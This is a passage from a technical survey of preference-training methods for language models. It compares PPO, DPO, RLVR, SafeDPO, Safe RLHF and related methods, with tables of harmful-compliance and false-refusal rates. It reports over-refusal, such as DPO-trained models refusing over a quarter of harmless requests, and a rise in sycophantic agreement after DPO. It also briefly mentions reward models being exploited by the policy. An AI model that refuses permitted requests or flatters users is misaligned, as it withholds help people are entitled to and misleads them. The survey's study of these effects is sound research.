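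This account is testable because it implies that online training should lose its advantage when producing a reply is no harder than judging it. With summaries of only two words, the advantage shrank to about 1 point. It vanished when the researchers scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written one. A reward model can apply that standard perfectly only if it knows the human summary, and knowing that summary makes it trivial to write one with a perfect score. An extra round of offline training still improved the overlap score a little, so the policies had not simply run out of room to improve. However, these results cover only summarization, and limiting summaries to two words changes more than how hard they are to write.

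If Swamy and colleagues are right, online training may matter less for refusals than for most other behaviour, because a refusal is easy to write once the model has recognised a dangerous request, while a reply that is both safe and useful is much harder. Several of the results above would fit this idea. Tang and colleagues found a smaller online advantage on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons than on its helpfulness ones, and PPO and DPO scored within a point of each other on safety on four of Ivison and colleagues' five datasets. In the Llama 2 experiments, iterative DPO caught up with PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. But none of these groups tested the idea, and plain DPO's failure on the Safe RLHF data shows that safety training can still fail when the SFT model and the comparisons are mismatched.

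### Comparisons since 2024

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared more methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* and tested how well safety carried over to new kinds of harmful prompts. They trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 9,700 general comparisons and 10,800 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used Llama 3.1 70B to judge the replies, and its verdicts matched those of human experts on 98.4% of a sample of safety judgements.

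The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered when it should have refused, with little randomness in the sampling. Only the prompts in the first column come from the dataset used in training. "Best of 16" means the SFT model wrote 16 replies and PPO's reward model picked one.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
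| Best of 16 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

Every preference-trained model looks fairly safe on familiar prompts, but ORPO and KTO did far worse than DPO and PPO on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only on PKU-SafeRLHF would have missed this gap. However, ORPO was designed to replace SFT, and here it followed an SFT stage that contained no safety data.

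The choice of comparison pairs probably explains why DPO did well in Janiak and colleagues' experiments but lagged far behind PPO in the Llama 2 results. For safety, Janiak and colleagues used only comparisons between a safe and an unsafe reply. Xu and colleagues found that DPO matched PPO on safety after the same kind of filtering. Janiak and colleagues also mixed in general comparisons, which encouraged helpful replies under both methods.

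With these settings, no method refused more than 2.2% of ordinary requests. These requests were not chosen to look dangerous, so the figure may not reflect how often the models refuse harmless requests that do. The researchers had to keep the KL divergence below 6 when tuning PPO, because false refusals rose steeply beyond that. Training harder for safety would have made the model less useful even on everyday prompts.

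The DPO model wrote long replies, which helped it offer constructive alternatives when it refused but made its ordinary answers wordy, while the PPO model was more concise. The DPO and KTO models stayed the most factually accurate on unfamiliar instructions. The DPO, PPO and KTO models all gave replies to the same prompt that were more alike in meaning than the SFT model's, although an average of three diversity measures differed little between methods.

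*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 versions of DPO under identical conditions, using 100 training runs and a statistical correction for multiple comparisons. The ranking of methods changed between models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. An earlier benchmark of 17 algorithms used 3,500 runs but only one model size, so it could not have detected such a change. At 1.5 billion parameters, a method called SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points, which the researchers treat as evidence against a theoretical argument that GRPO and DPO are equivalent.

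These reversals are a reason for caution about everything in this section. Most direct comparisons of PPO with DPO used models of 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the ranking at one size may not hold at another. The case for matching the data to the model is stronger, because the same result appears across chat, code and summaries.

### A way to decide

The evidence suggests settling the following questions in order:

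1. *What do the comparisons reward?* If they come from people who dislike refusals, both DPO and PPO will probably make the model less safe. A DPO run is a cheap way to find out, and Ivison and colleagues used it in just this way to screen their 14 datasets. The data should include dangerous requests, and also harmless requests that look dangerous, with a helpful answer preferred.

2. *Can a program check the answers?* For mathematics and code it often can, and this favours online reinforcement learning. There is no reward model to exploit, and DPO's results on competition programming were dreadful even with nearly perfect labels. RLOO and GRPO are alternatives to PPO here.

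3. *Would the SFT model write replies like those in the dataset?* If not, DPO needs help before it starts. More SFT on the preferred replies is the cheapest remedy, provided that those replies are safe. Generating new pairs with the SFT model and having them judged costs more but removes the mismatch at its source.

4. *How much computing is available?* With room for only two models and no capacity for generating text during training, the choice is DPO or another offline method. A team that can generate and judge replies in batches can run two or three rounds of iterative DPO, which was enough to match PPO's safety rate on Llama 2. Full online training is worth its cost mainly when the model must be safe and helpful on the same difficult prompts, or when the developer has many useful prompts without labels. Between PPO and GRPO, the recent large comparison of the two favoured PPO for small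 batches and small budgets.

5. *Which version does best on the developer's own tests?* Published rankings may not hold for a model of a different size, so it makes sense to train at least two candidates and save copies along the way. The tests should measure harmful compliance, false refusals and helpfulness separately, on prompts from outside the training data. A single average would have hidden the fact that PPO's safety lead in Ivison and colleagues' experiments came from one dataset, and a safety rate alone would have made the Llama 2 model that often declined to answer look like a success.

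## Where the preference step sits in a full training pipeline

Preference training is only part of building a chatbot. Developers who have published full training recipes usually run several stages, and some use DPO in one and PPO or GRPO in another. In InstructGPT, by contrast, the preference step was all of the training after SFT.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

For *Llama 2* (2023), researchers at Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Up to the fourth version, they relied on rejection sampling, in which the model generates several replies to a prompt and is then fine-tuned on the one the reward model scores highest, as if a person had written it. After that, they ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model.

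Rejection sampling draws many replies per prompt from the model as it stood at the start of the round, while PPO draws one reply per prompt from a policy that every earlier update has already changed. Meta's researchers point out that this difference becomes less pronounced when the whole cycle is repeated. PPO was slow for the 70-billion-parameter model. Each iteration took about 330 seconds, so the 200 to 400 iterations they ran would take between 18 and 37 hours.

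The researchers collected new comparisons for each round to keep the reward model accurate on the latest replies. They also checked their results with a second reward model, trained on public data, and saw no sign of overoptimisation. They suspected that the regular updates helped. But the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems after training only on samples from the second. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this, though the researchers give no figures.

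A year later, Meta replaced PPO with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons, trained a reward model, used rejection sampling to select from 10 to 30 replies per prompt, and then ran SFT followed by DPO. The reward model helped choose training examples, but the policy never trained directly on its scores. Meta had tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. It published no numbers for this comparison, so it is hard to know how well it had tuned PPO.

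The Llama 3 team also ran DPO mostly on the latest comparisons, between replies from the best models of earlier rounds. This kept the pairs close to what the policy would write, so the method was not the purely offline DPO that did badly on programming in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

They also changed the loss in two ways. They left out formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a reply, because these appear in both the preferred and the rejected reply, so DPO would push their probability up and down at once. With those tokens included, models sometimes repeated their endings or stopped abruptly. The team also added an SFT loss on the preferred reply, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop that reply's probability from falling.

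### Rewards that a program can check

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the models, data and code for *Tülu 3*. Their training recipe applies SFT, then DPO, then a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

RLVR keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a program. For a school mathematics problem, the program extracts the final number from the reply and compares it with the known answer. For an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs. A correct reply gets a reward of 10, and any other reply gets 0. Lambert and colleagues used PPO for this stage on about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics and half precise instructions.

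A learned reward model may well prefer a confident wrong answer, but a program that checks the number will reject it. However, the method needs a correct answer or a rule that a program can apply, and most questions about harm have neither. For example, a good reply to someone who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous depends on who seems to be asking and why, and sensible people may disagree about it. A program could check for a refusal or a helpline number, but a policy trained on that check would learn to include them everywhere. Tone is just as hard to check, and a rude reply with the correct answer still gets a reward of 10. Some harms by agents are exceptions, since a program can check whether an agent deleted a file it was told to leave alone.

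The team used DPO for preference training mostly for practical reasons. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used roughly 14 times as much machine time. PPO's average score was also slightly lower, although the team had not tried to tune its reward model.

Settings mattered more than the choice of method in a smaller test on UltraFeedback. The SFT model averaged 55.7, ordinary DPO 55.2, and the better of two PPO runs 55.5. A version of DPO that corrects for reply length scored from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The team chose the length-corrected version for the final models.

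Lambert and colleagues tested each model after every stage, so their results show how the preference step affected safety. The overall figure averages all their main benchmarks, and the safety figure averages six tests.

| Score | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Overall, 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Overall, 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Safety, 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
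| Safety, 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Safety, 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

At every size, DPO made the model better overall but less safe. A lack of safety data probably doesn't explain this, since about 15% of the prompts gathered for DPO concerned safety or requests the model should decline. The final 8B and 70B models still scored about 10 points higher on safety than Meta's own chat versions of the same base models. However, safety was the only skill for which the team had no separate set of unseen tests, so these scores may overstate how safe the models are.

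RLVR raised the 8B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 405B model's accuracy on the harder MATH problems from 59.9% to 67.3%. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a later family of open models trained in the same order. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the developers replaced PPO with GRPO in the last stage, so that stage no longer needed a reward model.

### Reinforcement learning at the centre

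In Tülu 3, checkable rewards added a few points at the end. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built most of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) around them. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with GRPO and no SFT, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with SFT on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. It then used rejection sampling and another round of SFT, which covered writing as well as reasoning. Finally, it trained the model for helpfulness and harmlessness in a second stage of reinforcement learning.

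According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek deliberately kept learned reward models, which were InstructGPT's main source of reward, out of the large reasoning stage because the policy might exploit them. The last stage added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, once the model's reasoning was solid enough that they would not undermine it.

### Learning from two weak replies

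DPO remained in use after this change, but partly for a different purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another family of open models, used it to improve reasoning beyond what SFT could achieve. It drew on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which found that a model can learn from a pair of replies even when neither is as good as what it could write itself.

The clearest example comes from *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026). The student model was Tülu 3 8B after SFT, which scored 76.0% on GSM8K. The training replies came from two smaller Llama models, which scored 75.7% and 44.4%.

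| Training | Student's GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| SFT on the better model's replies | 70.3% |
| SFT on the worse model's replies | 46.4% |
| DPO, preferring the better model's replies to the worse model's | 81.5% |

Imitating either model made the student worse, but learning from the difference between them made it better than both. A plausible explanation is that DPO's update cancels out much of what the two replies have in common, including their shared faults. If the better model checks its arithmetic slightly more often, the student can learn to check more often, even if both models check badly.

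The researchers generated pairs of replies with Qwen models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and always marked the larger model's reply as preferred, so no one had to judge the replies. The student model trained on these pairs averaged 0.4 points higher than the official Tülu 3 DPO model, whose training data used much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge.

Further SFT on strong replies had stopped improving Olmo 3, but its developers found the same replies useful again when they paired them with much worse ones for preference training. Getting this to work in a full pipeline was messy. Geng and Lambert recall models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. They also found that the weaker of two SFT models could be far ahead after DPO, so picking the best model at each stage may not produce the best final model.

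Preferring whatever a larger model writes also poses a safety risk, since the student may pick up bad habits that are more common in larger models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined Olmo 3 7B, whose DPO data included 125,000 pairs of this kind and 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with users at the expense of accuracy) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training on the unjudged pairs alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training on the judged pairs alone.

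### Many specialists, one student

By 2026, developers wanted one model to be good at mathematics, programming, web search, conversation and much else, but training for one skill often damaged another. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this the "see-saw" effect. To address it, Xiaomi trained a separate specialist model for each area with reinforcement learning, then combined the specialists' skills in a single student model, a method it named multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

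The student writes its own reply to each prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt grades every token:

advantage = ln [ teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for the token ]

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. Each token gets its own score, whereas RLVR gives one score for a whole reply. The student also trains on its own text, which avoids the mismatch that hurts offline DPO. Xiaomi's team could add checkable rewards to the same sum.

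The method spread quickly. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained its specialists with SFT and GRPO, then used more than ten of them as teachers, replacing its earlier mixed reinforcement learning stage. It compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because comparing only the token the student wrote gave noisy updates. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven and uses no checkable rewards in the merging stage. Even the tiny model in *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) had four teachers, for code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions.

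These recipes rely much less on human preferences. Xiaomi treated safety as one of several specialist areas and used a language model to score replies for helpfulness and safety against detailed written criteria. DeepSeek went further and stopped using reward models that output only a score. For tasks that no program can check, the policy judges replies against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this method needs few human annotations and scores replies very robustly. However, a model that grades its own work may miss the same problems when grading as it does when writing.

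It is also unclear how well the student retains a safety specialist's behaviour after the merger. Xiaomi's team compared the student with the best available teacher on 12 benchmarks, none of which measured safety. The student scored higher on eight, but trailed by 3.9 points on creative writing and 6.3 on a web-search test.

*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that the merged student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, because feedback on following instructions varied several times more than feedback on mathematics and dominated the updates. Rescaling each specialist's feedback reduced the imbalance. A safety teacher's feedback could similarly have too little effect on the student if it is weak, or make the student refuse too much if it is strong.

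Not every developer has adopted this approach. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists three models from 2026 whose published recipes don't use it: MAI-Thinking-1, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

### What is left of the choice between PPO and DPO

These recipes come mostly from developers who release their models for others to run, and they may not represent the rest of the industry. When *Tülu 3* came out in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. Lambert and Timbers give a second-hand account that closed recipes of that year used many stages of RLHF. OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers from 2022 are poor evidence about their current models. A claim that a particular closed model uses PPO or DPO is a guess unless its developer has confirmed it.

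In late 2026, a team with one set of comparisons and one preference stage to run still has to choose between PPO and DPO. A full pipeline can combine methods. Tülu 3 used DPO for preferences and PPO for checkable answers, and many newer recipes train specialist models with GRPO and then train the final model to match their probabilities. The main decisions for developers of these pipelines are where the reward for each kind of prompt will come from, when to apply it, and how much weight to give it relative to the others. For harm, the source of the reward is the hardest part, because someone still has to compare replies or write down what a good one looks like.

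## Training for harmlessness as a separate objective

The simplest way to train for harmlessness is to tell labellers to count harm against a reply, then run ordinary preference training. But this does not guarantee safety, because labellers give each pair of replies a single verdict covering both helpfulness and harm, so they can still prefer a thorough answer to a dangerous question over a refusal. Several methods therefore handle harm separately from helpfulness.

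### What a single score allows

In an example from *Safe RLHF*, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and warns of the legal risks, while the other gives a fuller, better-organised answer.

If the overall score is the help rating minus a weighted harm rating, a helpful enough answer can outscore a refusal whatever the weight. Suppose the fuller answer rates 6 for help and 3 for harm, and the refusal rates 1 for help and −2 for harm. With a harm weight of 0.5, the fuller answer scores 4.5 and the refusal scores 2. A weight of 2 reverses the order, with 0 for the fuller answer and 5 for the refusal. But at that weight, an answer with 12 for help and the same harm rating as the fuller answer would score 6, more than the refusal.

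A helpfulness score alone is also a poor indicator of safety. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier set of harm comparisons, found no significant correlation between a reply's helpfulness reward and whether people had labelled it safe.

*Safe RLHF* tested a combined judgement by having crowd workers give one overall preference for each pair of replies, then training a model on these preferences with PPO. The model became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than it did with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The combined labels were also worse. Researchers checked a tenth of them and approved fewer than 80% of that sample, compared with at least 90% for the separate labels.

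### A reward model and a cost model

Safe RLHF trains two models on the same pairs of replies. The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. The cost model learns from the harm comparisons and from labels marking each reply as safe or unsafe, and gives more harmful replies higher scores. If C is the cost, y_w the more harmful reply and y_l the less harmful one, its loss is

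loss = −ln σ( C(y_w) − C(y_l) ) − ln σ( s_w C(y_w) ) − ln σ( s_l C(y_l) )

where σ is the logistic function and s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the other two push unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below it.

When two replies both give bomb-making instructions, costs of 3 and 1 produce the same first term, 0.13, as costs of −1 and −3. But the other terms add 0.36 in the first case and 4.36 in the second. The cost model therefore learns which reply is worse and that both are unacceptable.

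The researchers wanted to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every reply at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every reply, so they settled for a limit on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

where developers can raise d to make the limit stricter. This is a big concession. If 99 replies each cost −1 and one costs 50, the average is −0.49, and with d at zero the policy meets the limit despite one terrible reply.

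To enforce the limit, training gives the policy a score of reward minus λ times cost. The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as an adjustable price on harm. It rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the update as

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × J

where J is the left-hand side of the limit above, estimated from a moving average of recent costs, and α is a step size. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and J is 2, λ rises to 1.22. If J is −2, it falls to 0.82. The PPO updates also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a high price on harm does not make them too large.

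In the serial-killer example, the fuller answer wins when λ is 0.5 and the refusal wins when λ is 2. λ keeps rising for as long as the policy writes too many harmful replies, so developers don't have to guess the right value. The researchers compared this with seven fixed weights on harm, ranging from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal to the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the resulting models below the one trained with Safe RLHF.

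The researchers ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round, the current model wrote replies, crowd workers labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before updating the policy. From the second round, they also attacked the model and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set.

Crowd workers found that the share of harmful replies on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also gave the final model a higher Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons, than Alpaca, by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. If the ratings are accurate, people would choose its reply over Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

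Those are large gains from a weak starting model. The three rounds also added new data and attack prompts, so the gains can't all be attributed to the separate cost model. Some of the test prompts came from the same attack sessions as the training prompts, and every test conversation was a single turn.

For Llama 2, Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but combined their scores with a fixed rule. Training used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to produce harm, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. A high helpfulness score therefore cannot make up for a low safety score, although this depends on where the developers set the cut-off.

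*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that try to improve on Safe RLHF's limit on average harm. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets the limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### SafeDPO

Safe RLHF needs everything that PPO needs, plus a cost model. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the safety labels into DPO. It returns to the stricter goal that no reply should be unsafe, and treats every unsafe reply as having a reward of minus infinity. The best policy then gives unsafe replies zero probability and divides the probability among the safe ones according to helpfulness.

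In practice, this means editing the preference pairs. Suppose a user asks how to get through a neighbour's locked door, and labellers have compared replies for helpfulness alone. SafeDPO handles the possible pairs as follows:

| Preferred reply | Rejected reply | What SafeDPO does | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests asking the neighbour | Refuses without explanation | Keeps the pair | 0.69 |
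| Suggests asking the neighbour | Explains how to pick the lock | Keeps the pair and adds a margin | 2.13 |
| Explains how to pick the lock | Refuses without explanation | Swaps the pair and adds a margin | 2.13 |
| Explains lock-picking in detail | Explains lock-picking vaguely | Discards the pair | None |

For pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, SafeDPO subtracts a number, Δ, from the usual DPO margin:

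loss = −ln σ( DPO margin − Δ )

The table uses a Δ of 2. At the start of training, the DPO margin is zero, and a safe–unsafe pair has a weight of 0.88 in the update, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. When the margin reaches 2, the loss is still 0.69, compared with 0.13 in ordinary DPO. Training therefore continues to widen the margin between the two replies for longer.

Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the best policy. That policy gives the unsafe reply a probability of zero, so the ideal margin is infinite with or without Δ. In practice, training stops long before it reaches that policy, so Δ can still affect the result. *BSO* (2026), which proposes another way to train for safety, describes Δ as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Because the ideal margin is infinite, the loss also always rewards a wider margin, which is the weakness that led Azar and colleagues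 to develop IPO.

The first version of the method, by Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), did not yet include the rule for discarding pairs. It kept pairs with two unsafe replies in their original order, which would teach the model to prefer the more helpful of two harmful answers. Removing such pairs had also made ordinary DPO safer in Xu and colleagues' Llama 2 experiments.

For the main tests, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and then trained it with several methods. One of the rival methods, SACPO, trains for helpfulness first, then safety. They also tested the models on XSTest's 250 harmless requests and 200 dangerous ones, with GPT-5.1 judging the replies.

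| Training | Harmless requests refused | Safe replies to dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, using only pairs whose preferred reply is safe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

The top row shows that a model learns little about safety from helpfulness labels. Keeping only pairs with a safe preferred reply helped a little, but the model also needed pairs in which the rejected reply was unsafe. SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe replies than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more harmless requests. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict constraint, which makes the model cautious about borderline requests.

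Human raters scored SafeDPO and Safe RLHF almost equally on 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. On a scale from 0 to 1, SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF scored 0.932 and 0.497. The SFT model was much less safe, at 0.43, but more helpful, at 0.868. Some of the drop in helpfulness from the SFT model was intended, because many of the questions were requests for something dangerous. GPT-4, however, rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the methods, and Kim and colleagues suspect that it gave safer replies extra credit for helpfulness.

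### Written rules

Harm labels show which reply is less harmful, but not why. Constitutional AI replaces the human harm labels with a model's judgements based on written principles. Anthropic's researchers first had a helpful model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers against a principle, and rewrite them. They used the rewritten answers for SFT. A model then compared pairs of new replies using a principle drawn from a list of 16, and the researchers trained the reward model on these harm comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage stayed much the same.

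Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human harm labels, and it usually explained its objections instead of avoiding the question. The researchers had told the workers to prefer less evasive answers when both replies were harmless, which partly explains the second result. Too much training made the model harsh towards users and prone to stock phrases.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in December 2024, goes further by teaching the rules to the model being trained. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety policy, reasoning about how the policy applies. A judge model selects the good examples, and SFT trains on them with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall it. In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge model with access to the safety policy scores the replies. The policy and the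 judge replace human comparisons and human-written answers in this safety training.

OpenAI reported that its o1 models, trained in this way, were harder to trick into giving harmful answers than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 had much more training in reasoning than GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show how much the safety method contributed.

Written rules are easier to inspect and revise than thousands of individual judgements. But they still have to specify what the model should do in difficult cases, and a judge model can misapply them.

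### The cost in refusals and quality

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) measured harmful replies, refusals of harmless requests and general quality in eight model families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3. Their paper, *Suan*, introduces a rival method of the same name, so they had an interest in finding faults in other methods.

They fine-tuned pretrained models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on Alpaca's general instructions, then trained them on about 27,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. For DPO, they paired safe replies with unsafe ones. The table averages their published results over all eight families. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply, averaged over four test sets. Over-refusal is averaged over XSTest and OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that look dangerous. A language model scored quality from 1 to 5 on three sets of ordinary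 instructions.

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.8% | 3.0% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 28.5% | 3.69 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 5.6% | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 19.2% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 5.7% | 4.16 |

DPO made the models much safer, but they refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests. For example, the Mistral model trained with DPO refused to give the steps to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, saying that this was malicious and illegal. IPO preserved helpfulness but left many more harmful replies than DPO did. With IPO, attacks succeeded on average about 11% of the time against Llama 3.1 and 33% against Falcon 3.

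SafeDPO had the lowest attack success and by far the lowest quality. On one set of ordinary instructions, Gemma 2's quality score fell from 4.37 to 2.13, while Qwen 3's fell only from 4.31 to 4.03. Cherednichenko and Klypa disregard the safety scores of the models that deteriorated most, because a model that writes nonsense is unlikely to give usable dangerous advice. Their setup may also have put SafeDPO at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF before applying SafeDPO, whereas Cherednichenko and Klypa used only Alpaca data for SFT. The same kind of mismatch hurt DPO in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

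Suan's loss has two parts:

loss = −ln σ( ln π(y_w) − ln π(y_l) + τ ) + β × drift

As before, y_w is the preferred reply. The drift term grows when the probability of either reply rises above or falls below its value under the reference model. SafeDPO subtracts a margin to keep pushing safe and unsafe replies apart, but Suan adds a margin, τ, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly soon stop affecting training. Cherednichenko and Klypa expected this to reduce over-refusal. The drift term also limits drops in the probability of preferred replies, which were large with DPO and SafeDPO.

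Suan's average attack success was nearly twice DPO's, despite the abstract's claim of "superior safety alignment". Suan's advantage was in balancing safety, refusals and quality. That comparison is also biased in Suan's favour, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its τ partly by scores on three of the test sets, while the rival methods used their published default settings. They did not compare Suan with PPO or Safe RLHF, and they left deliberate attempts to get around the training for future work.

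They also varied β on Llama 3.1. Raising it steadily brought the model closer to the reference model with Suan, but not reliably with DPO or SafeDPO. At a β of 0.01, DPO's quality collapsed, which made its attack success meaningless. Developers using DPO for safety therefore can't rely on β to balance safety against helpfulness predictably.

### Teaching the model when not to refuse

The choice of training data probably explains many of DPO's false refusals. If every preferred reply is a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing more often, whatever the request. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for this in *Safe at the Margins*. They worked with Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore, and an 8-billion-parameter model called SEA-Lion.

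Each unsafe prompt had a pair of answers, a refusal written by GPT-4o and SEA-Lion's original answer. Each safe prompt had only a single good answer. DPO needs pairs, so it could learn only from the unsafe prompts, while KTO, which doesn't need them, could use both kinds of prompt.

| Training | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original SEA-Lion | 50.5% | 0.2% |
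| SFT | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then KTO on both kinds | 8.7% | 1.0% |

Without the safe prompts, KTO refused more harmless requests than DPO after SFT. Adding them almost eliminated these refusals, so the difference came from the data, not KTO's loss. Lim and colleagues did not test DPO with pairs for safe prompts in which a helpful answer is preferred to a needless refusal.

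SFT alone achieved most of the reduction in toxicity. The abstract gives the reduction as 99%, but the fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is about 83%. An automatic classifier measured toxicity, so its errors may account for some of the remaining differences between methods.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) also favours doing SFT before DPO, but for a different reason. SFT alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, while DPO alone improved safety but made the writing worse. Using both produced fluent, safe replies.

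DPO can also fail to teach refusal at all. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three unsuccessful attempts to use DPO to stop it complying with harmful requests. In one, the model learned to rank the training pairs almost perfectly, but its replies did not change. According to the report, DPO compares two complete replies, while the model's behaviour depends heavily on the first token it chooses. If a model starts out very likely to comply and has few training examples, learning to rank the pairs may not change that first token.

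### Adjusting the balance after training

All of these methods fix the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training. Merging models is one way to adjust it later. A variant of SACPO combines the parameters of its helpful model with those of its safer one. In Kim and colleagues' XSTest results, it refused 1.2% of harmless requests and replied safely to 84.5% of dangerous ones.

Preference vectors, a technique from 2025, make this kind of merging adjustable. Researchers train separate copies of a model for helpfulness and harmlessness and work out how each preference changes the parameters. They can then add these changes to the original model in any proportion. Suppose a parameter is 0.50, helpfulness training raises it by 0.04, and harmlessness training lowers it by 0.02. Adding all of the first change and half of the second gives 0.53.

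The technique reportedly gave smooth control over the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and improved helpfulness without excessive caution. A developer could use a stricter setting for a children's tutor than for a tool that helps security researchers, without retraining the model. But parameters interact, so a combination of two well-tested models needs its own safety tests.

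## How training on refusals can make a model less safe

In the earlier DPO example with β at 0.1, the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.31 even though the preferred reply's log-probability dropped by 2, because the rejected reply's dropped by 12. The model became about seven times less likely (e² ≈ 7.4) to write the reply it was supposed to learn.

In likelihood displacement, the preferred replies become less likely on average even though the loss is improving. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so any probability that the two replies in a pair lose together must go to other replies. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the displacement benign if the replies that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, for example if one polite refusal replaces another, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as replies with the opposite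 meaning.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

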